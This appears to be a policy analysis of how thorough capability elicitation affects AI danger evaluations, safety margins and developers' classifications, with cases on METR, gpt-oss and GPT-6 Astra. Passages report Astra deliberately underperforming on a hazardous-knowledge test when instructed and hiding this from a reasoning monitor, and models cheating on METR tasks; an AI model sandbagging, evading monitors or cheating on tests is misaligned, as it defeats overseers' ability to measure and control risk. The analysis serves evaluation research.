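Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is above a capability threshold. Thorough elicitation would cost $200,000 and settle the question. If the model is above the threshold, safeguards would cost $10 million and prevent any harm. Without them, there is a 5% chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage. Society gains from thorough elicitation, because safeguards on a dangerous model prevent an expected $50 million of damage. But if the developer expects to pay for only 10% of any damage,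 releasing a dangerous model without safeguards costs it an expected $5 million, which is less than the safeguards cost, so it does better not to find out. Thorough elicitation is worth the money to the developer only if it expects to pay for more than 22% of the damage.

A subsidy would help little here. If someone else paid the whole $200,000, the figure would fall only from 22% to 20%, because the developer is deterred mainly by what it would lose from a high score. A poor student, by contrast, wants a higher score but can't afford the preparation. Money for elicitation would probably do more good if it went to evaluators who lose nothing when a model scores high.

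Several things counter a developer's incentive to get a low score. Liability is the most direct, and the example shows that it can reverse the incentive if the developer expects to pay enough. That depends on whether anyone could trace an accident to the model and whether the company could afford the damages. Developers also care about their reputations. If a company reports that its model cannot do something and outsiders soon show that it can, people will trust its next report less. Unintentionally low scores have been overturned before, as when a better scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a security benchmark. Reputation is a weaker deterrent for abilities that few outsiders are able or allowed to test.

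Customers also give developers a reason to invest in preparation. A developer that sells a coding model has to learn how to get good work out of it, and much of that knowledge also applies to breaking into computers. It would be hard to advertise the model as the best programmer on the market while reporting that it is very bad at finding security flaws. Commercial work gives less protection against misleadingly low scores where no commercial use is close to the danger, as with some kinds of weapons research. It may also prepare the model for the wrong conditions, since people usually supervise a coding product while it works, but in an evaluation the model works alone.

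None of this is evidence that a developer has deliberately used weak elicitation in a danger evaluation. Weak elicitation can also come from haste or a shortage of people who know how to do it well.

The EU's Code of Practice tries to address the incentive by making effort an obligation. It requires evaluators to match the relevant misusers and suggests 20 business days. A regulator can check the number of days fairly easily, and perhaps the token budget, but would find it much harder to check whether the team was as skilled as a determined attacker. The same difficulty led Coate and Loury to rule out paying people for how hard they study.

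### What an outside evaluator takes on trust

An outside evaluator has no reason to want a low score, but it depends on the developer for access and information. METR depended on OpenAI in this way when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025. METR assessed whether OpenAI's models might, within six months, greatly speed up AI research or be able to survive on their own outside human control. It concluded that both were unlikely.

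METR estimated that the model's time horizon at a 50% chance of success was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then checked whether it might have underrated the model. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any of its previous evaluations, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. OpenAI's own Codex scaffold seemed to do much worse than METR's, although METR could not run the two on exactly the same tasks. The estimate rose to about three and a half hours when METR left out seven faulty tasks, and to five and a quarter hours when it also counted as successes the runs in which the model had cheated.

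METR could not check everything this way, so it sent OpenAI a list of questions. It summarised the answers as assurances, including these:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The abilities that METR measured were in line with the growth in training compute.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.
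- OpenAI had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools that it knew would drastically improve performance.
- OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. The one about elicitation techniques matters most here, because an evaluator cannot test a technique it has never heard of. That statement also covers only drastic improvements. METR's most pessimistic projection was a time horizon of about 13.5 hours by April 2026, and it considered horizons of up to 20 hours still short of dangerous. A private technique that made the horizon 50% longer would have closed that gap, and might not have counted as drastic.

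METR also had little time. It received an early version of the model on November 4 and what became the final version on November 7. On November 12 it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. The whole evaluation took two weeks, about half the minimum that the EU's Code suggests.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the published report. METR says both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Readers can reason about this much as an admissions officer reasons about a missing SAT score. A favorable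 report is weaker evidence if the developer could have blocked an unfavorable one, even if it has never used that power.

### Studies of models that are already out of date

University researchers usually neither gain nor lose when a model scores badly, but their published results can still understate what AI can do. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers, most of them published between 2022 and April 2026, that tested language models on practical tasks in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. They used Epoch AI's index to compare each paper's strongest model with the strongest one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

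The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not state when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication when they could not find one. The median gap would be 14.84 points with no delay and 3.83 with a delay of a year. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, it was 3.52. Those papers may also have been prepared more carefully than average in other ways, but the figure suggests that much of the headline gap could come from slow publication.

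Gringras and Salahshoor call the problem the "publication elicitation gap", a name that may mislead readers about what they measured. The 10.45 points are the difference between two models' positions on an index, so they reflect the choice of model. A paper that tested the strongest model with a terrible prompt would have a gap of zero. Any loss from poor elicitation is additional to the measured gap.

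That further loss is hard to estimate because papers report so little about their methods. Among papers that tested a model capable of extended reasoning and whose full text the researchers could obtain, 21% reported whether extended reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such losses could add up with nine successive downgrades that lower a score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9%. But the three steps based on direct measurements also replace the model with an older one, and the other six are estimates, so the example does not separate the effects of elicitation and model choice either.

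Cost probably explains some of the gap. A leading model at a high reasoning setting can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a smaller one from the same company, and many research grants do not cover that expense. The audit found no sign that authors chose weak models to make AI look bad. Papers with negative conclusions used models slightly closer to the best available than papers with positive conclusions did, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

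Readers can easily miss this because about half of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. In 185 of the 3,868 papers from early 2026, the strongest model tested was GPT-3.5 or an older model.

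## When better elicitation changes the classification

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for using a new model's test results to decide on safeguards. All three frameworks rely more on judgement than the phrase "capability threshold" suggests.

### How the developers classify a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model reaches High in the first area if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could make one itself without human help. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

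No single test can show whether a model fits these descriptions. OpenAI begins with automated tests, each of which has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies. It bases its judgement on all the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations.

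Under the framework, testers should approximate what an attacker could get out of the model by using the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers set by training), testers should also fine-tune the model. OpenAI treats even this result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and accounts for the uncertainty without setting a margin for it.

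Better elicitation cannot help if the threshold is in the wrong place. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, points out that the High threshold in cybersecurity requires that a model be able to automate attacks. A model could make human hackers far more dangerous before it reached that point.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had written in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. But it still used the 2025 definition when it declared its first Critical model two weeks after the August announcement.

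Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4 since July) also describes its thresholds mostly in words. A model crosses the automated research threshold if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. In the rules for these reports, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk but sets no procedure for elicitation.

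Anthropic's first policy was more specific. It tied levels of ability to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It also required a safety buffer that allowed for models six times larger in scale. In an October 2024 review that is still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. Some of its evaluations had also left out basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason in steps or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have missed much and began tracking such gaps. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushing elicitation.

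Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in place since April 2026, sets tracked capability levels below its critical capability levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the update, a model that reaches a tracked level gets a closer assessment and some safeguards before it reaches a critical one. A tracked level therefore works much like a safety margin subtracted from the critical threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that starts with early-warning tests and ends with an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all three developers among seven companies whose policies address elicitation, though its undated count may refer to earlier versions of those policies.

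### A rule with a safety margin

None of these frameworks contains a formula for the final classification, but a simple one shows what better elicitation can do. An evaluator classes a model as above the threshold T when

score + safety margin ≥ T

Suppose T is 50, and the evaluator tests three invented models twice, first with basic elicitation and then with better elicitation.

| Model | First score + margin | First classification | Second score + margin | Second classification |
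|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 + 10 = 43 | Below | 62, with any margin | Above |
| B | 5 + 5 = 10 | Below | 15 + 5 = 20 | Below |
| C | 42 + 10 = 52 | Above, as a precaution | 44 + 3 = 47 | Below |

The first test understated model A's ability by at least 29 points, so a margin of 10 was much too small. A margin of 17 would have been enough for the right decision. Model B's margin of 5 was also too small, since its score rose by 10 points, but this did not affect the decision because B is far from the threshold.

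Better elicitation raised Model C's score by 2 points but lowered its classification. The evaluator had originally added 10 points for ability that the first test might have missed. After a more thorough search, a margin of 3 was enough, so the adjusted score fell by 5 points.

This is what an evaluator should expect if its margins are cautious. Suppose that scores from basic elicitation are an average of 10 points below ability, with an SD of 10, and scores from thorough elicitation are an average of 1 point below, with an SD of 2. The evaluator accepts a 5% chance that ability is higher than the score plus the margin. On a normal curve, that requires

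margin = average shortfall + 1.645 × SD of the shortfall

which is about 26 points for basic elicitation and 4 for thorough elicitation. A model that scores 30 in the basic test gets a total of 56 and counts as above the threshold. Thorough elicitation raises its score to 39 on average, but its total falls to 43. About three times out of four, such a model ends up below 50. The margin had one part for the expected shortfall, most of which moves into the score, and another for uncertainty, most of which disappears.

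A margin that shrinks with better testing also gives developers a commercial reason to test. In the previous section's example, a developer had a 20% chance of owning a dangerous model and preferred not to find out, because a model nobody had tested thoroughly needed no safeguards. Suppose a model without thorough testing is instead classified as above the threshold. The developer must then pay $10 million for safeguards unless it runs thorough tests. Those tests cost $200,000 and leave a 20% chance of having to pay the $10 million, for an average total of $2.2 million. The developer might still be tempted to run weak tests and call them thorough, so someone outside the company would have to judge their quality.

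No fixed margin can cover a model that underperforms on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra lowered its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to underperform. A 16-point margin would have covered this drop, but a model that can choose its score could just as well drop 30 points. When researchers also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had missed deliberately. Astra was following instructions, so these results do not show that it would underperform on its own.

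### What moved real classifications

The next table lists decisions from 2025 and 2026 in which elicitation or precaution might have mattered. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for its sets of required safeguards.

| Model and area | Elicitation added | Change in score | Change in classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biological and other weapons (May 2025) | None reported separately | No comparison | ASL-2 to ASL-3, as a precaution |
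| gpt-oss-120b, biology and cybersecurity (August 2025) | Fine-tuning to make the model as dangerous as possible | Still generally below the score of o3, an earlier model | None; below High |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research (February 2026) | None reported separately | No comparison | None; below the threshold |
| GPT-6 Astra, High threshold in biology (September 2026) | None, but OpenAI counted refusals as successes | 63% to 90% on one test | High, as a precaution |
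| GPT-6 Astra, Critical threshold in biology (September 2026) | A version trained not to refuse | 0.40 to 0.35 on one test, 0.42 to 0.45 on another | None; below Critical |
| GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity (August to September 2026) | More tests, including runs of 12 to 41 hours | No comparison on the same test | "Cannot rule out" Critical to Critical |

Better elicitation alone did not move a model across a threshold in any of these cases. The classification did not change in the two cases that come closest to isolating the effect of elicitation, gpt-oss and Astra's Critical tests in biology.

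OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, so anyone with enough computing power could fine-tune it. Before the release, OpenAI tested what a well-equipped attacker could do with the model. It trained the model to stop refusing and to do as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks, using the training methods it uses for its own products. The fine-tuned model still generally did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High in both areas. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training.

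That conclusion is stronger than one from an ordinary test, because few attackers have OpenAI's skill or equipment. But it depended on the methods of 2025. A later team with better training data could elicit more capability from the same weights, which OpenAI can't take back.

### Precaution with a stronger model

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep ASL-2 safeguards only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. This rule includes a safety margin but doesn't quantify it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with a basic technical background make weapons. But it could not rule this out, as it had for earlier models, so it applied ASL-3 safeguards.

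The classification changed because a more capable model no longer had a margin below the threshold. Nothing suggests that the earlier models would have reached the threshold with better elicitation. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also excluded all sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who want to steal the model, from the threats that ASL-3 security has to stop. So a change in the label does not necessarily show how much protection a model has gained.

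OpenAI first took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a computer. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

In February 2026, Anthropic made the opposite decision for Claude Opus 4.6, placing it below the threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which its policy would have required only above the threshold. A developer can therefore respond to uncertainty by adding some of the safeguards without changing the classification.

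### Refusals in Astra's biology tests

OpenAI ran four tests for the High threshold in biology. The virology test and the test of tacit knowledge (practical know-how that scientists rarely write down) are multiple-choice. The other two require short written answers about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. For three of the tests, the indicative threshold is based on the scores of strong human experts, around the 80th percentile. For the tacit knowledge test, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

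| Test | Indicative threshold (%) | Astra's score (%) | Score with refusals counted as successes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| ProtocolQA (published procedures) | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Tacit knowledge | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished procedures) | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

Astra passed two thresholds with its ordinary score and three with its adjusted score. The adjustment works like a safety margin that varies by test, from 4 points on ProtocolQA to nearly 27 on tacit knowledge.

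The tacit knowledge test has 60 questions, so Astra got the equivalent of 38 right and refused, or only partly answered, another 16. It needed 10 of those 16 to reach 80%. It got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%, and would have passed if it knew the refused topics equally well. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out when it scores its own tests, which would give the same 86% here. The refused questions may be harder than the rest, but they would have to be much harder to bring the score below 80%.

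When refusals count as successes, training a model to refuse more raises its adjusted score, and a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI noticed that Astra refused more than earlier models and attributes most of the large jumps in some reported scores to its safety training, not to greater ability.

Testing a version of the model trained not to refuse would give a better answer than either method. OpenAI used such a version for several of the Critical tests. One requires the model to predict how changes to a human protein affect its function, and another to predict how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. On the protein test, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the version without refusals 0.35, with an indicative threshold of 0.60. On the coronavirus test, they scored 0.42 and 0.45, with a threshold of 0.75. Astra would evidently have fallen below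 these thresholds even without refusals. Its position resembles model B's, though it was not as far below. Other elicitation, such as fine-tuning on specialised data, might have raised the scores more.

The High classification is closer to model C's. OpenAI calls it precautionary and says that laboratory studies of how much the model helps people "may ultimately change this conclusion". OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed have become too easy to be informative. If novices with Astra's help did no better in a laboratory than novices without it, OpenAI could lower the classification because of a more relevant test rather than better elicitation, even though the original test scores stayed the same.

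### How Astra became Critical in cybersecurity

To be rated Critical in cybersecurity, a model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was rated High. On August 7, 2026, after several days of testing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the classification.

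Most of the move from High to Critical came from the stronger model. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out how a program functions without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts and Sol solved 68.7%. Astra also used about a quarter as many output tokens. Of 22 flaws in software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain its models, Astra exploited 10 and Sol exploited one. OpenAI gave both models the same tests, so the difference can't be due to extra elicitation for Astra.

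Some of the scores overstate Astra's ability. Even at its lowest reasoning setting, it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. But in one task it failed to exploit the intended flaw and used another from its training data instead. OpenAI then built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol and discovered two previously unknown flaws.

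The step from "cannot rule out" to Critical is more interesting here because it concerns a single model. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, with web access, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (copies of itself that shared the work). The experts supervised the runs for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours and the browser in 29. The experts then found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the release version.

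If the testers had stopped every run after one day, they would still have recorded a success on the operating system but a failure on the browser, much as a small token budget produces failures on long tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how Astra would have done with fewer subagents or a simpler scaffold, so readers can't tell how much the subagents and scaffold contributed. Astra was still in development, so the versions tested in August and September may also have differed.

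The classification also depended on judgement, because OpenAI had to decide whether one browser, one operating system and a set of benchmarks amounted to "many" well-protected systems. It decided that they did. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges with real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Elicitation may explain part of the disagreement, since Irregular's tests had no internet access and OpenAI's experts allowed it, but the targets also differed.

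The new classification in September changed safeguards less than it might seem, because OpenAI had already begun in August to monitor all use of Astra with tools and to pause work that did not meet its new security rules. The precautionary classification had the main practical effects of a confirmed one, just as model C would have needed safeguards after its first test.

### Classifications that change on paper

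A model's classification can also change because its developer rewrites the framework. In 2025, OpenAI removed the low and medium levels from its first version because they had made no difference to how the company worked. Google DeepMind introduced tracked levels in April 2026, which could change a model's status even if its scores stayed the same. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to fit the danger more closely.

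Anthropic made its decision about Opus 4.6 two weeks before it completely rewrote its policy. The new version, which Anthropic (2026) introduced on February 24, has a different threshold for automated AI research. Comparing the classification of Opus 4.6 with that of a later Claude model therefore wouldn't isolate the effect of elicitation. To show that effect, a developer would have to test the same version of a model under the same framework with both weak and strong elicitation, and classify it each time. It could do this with little extra work by keeping the results of its first, basic tests and publishing them alongside the final ones.

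### Limited places and fixed thresholds

Suppose models A, B and C were applicants for a single place at a college. With poor preparation they score 33, 5 and 42, so C gets in. With good preparation they score 62, 15 and 44, so A gets in instead. C loses the place despite scoring slightly higher than before, because A improved more. With a capability threshold, A's score has no effect on C's classification, so all three models could be above the threshold, or none.

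If every applicant gains 20 points, the college raises its cutoff by 20 and admits the same people. The threshold for AI models stays fixed, so the same gain across all models means that more of them need safeguards. To keep their thresholds fixed, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as the comparison for its new weapons threshold. Without a fixed date, each new model would look only slightly more dangerous than the last, even after years of progress.

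Limited places reduce the value of targeted investment in applicants. If tutoring lets a student with an ability of 120 take a place from one with an ability of 115, the college fills that place with a student 5 points more able, but the other student loses it. This is why the GRE could decide a third of the places in the policy master's degree and raise the average grade by only 0.05. The best case for paying for tutoring is that the first student would benefit more from the place, or that it is unfair for students to lose places because they could not afford to prepare. Tutoring that teaches useful mathematics is also valuable regardless of who gets in.

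Families have reason to spend more on test preparation than it is worth to society, because part of what they gain is a place that another applicant loses. But developers may spend too little on testing for dangerous abilities. Public funding for test preparation therefore mainly makes the competition fairer, while funding for elicitation can protect people without disadvantaging other developers, except perhaps by taking up testers' time.

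The thresholds depend partly on what other companies do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. A high score for a competitor's model can therefore affect the safeguards either company applies to its own model, though not that model's score.

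### When more elicitation is worth the cost

Better elicitation is useful for classification only if it might change the decision. Its expected value is

(chance of catching a missed danger × net harm avoided) + (chance of removing unneeded safeguards × their cost) − cost of elicitation

In the previous section's example, safeguards cost $10 million and prevented an expected $50 million of damage from a dangerous model, a net benefit of $40 million. Thorough elicitation cost $200,000. For a model classed as below the threshold, elicitation is worthwhile for society if it has more than a 0.5% chance of revealing that the model is dangerous. For a model classed as above, it needs more than a 2% chance of showing that the safeguards are unnecessary. Few models near a threshold would fail the condition that applies to them.

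Unneeded safeguards waste money and can disrupt users' work. OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Many users would benefit from evidence that a model was harmless enough to do without such safeguards.

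The case for not spending money on better elicitation is clearest for model B, because its score would have to rise tenfold to reach the threshold and better elicitation only tripled it. But evaluators should still try each new kind of elicitation on a few models that seem safe, because model A scored 17 points below the threshold until someone tested it properly. A large gap is reassuring only if the evaluator knows how far better elicitation usually moves scores for similar models and tasks.

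More elicitation also has little value once a model is clearly above a threshold or has the highest possible score. Astra reached 100% on ExploitBench at the lowest setting, so a better scaffold could not have raised the result. OpenAI learned more from new flaws and real targets. It has retired its older capture-the-flag exercises for the same reason. A model that has crossed one threshold may still need more testing for the next, as Astra did in biology after OpenAI decided to treat it as High.

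Elicitation should be most thorough before a developer publishes a model's weights. OpenAI's framework calls for new assessments as elicitation improves, but a developer that finds its first classification was wrong cannot add safeguards once the weights are public.
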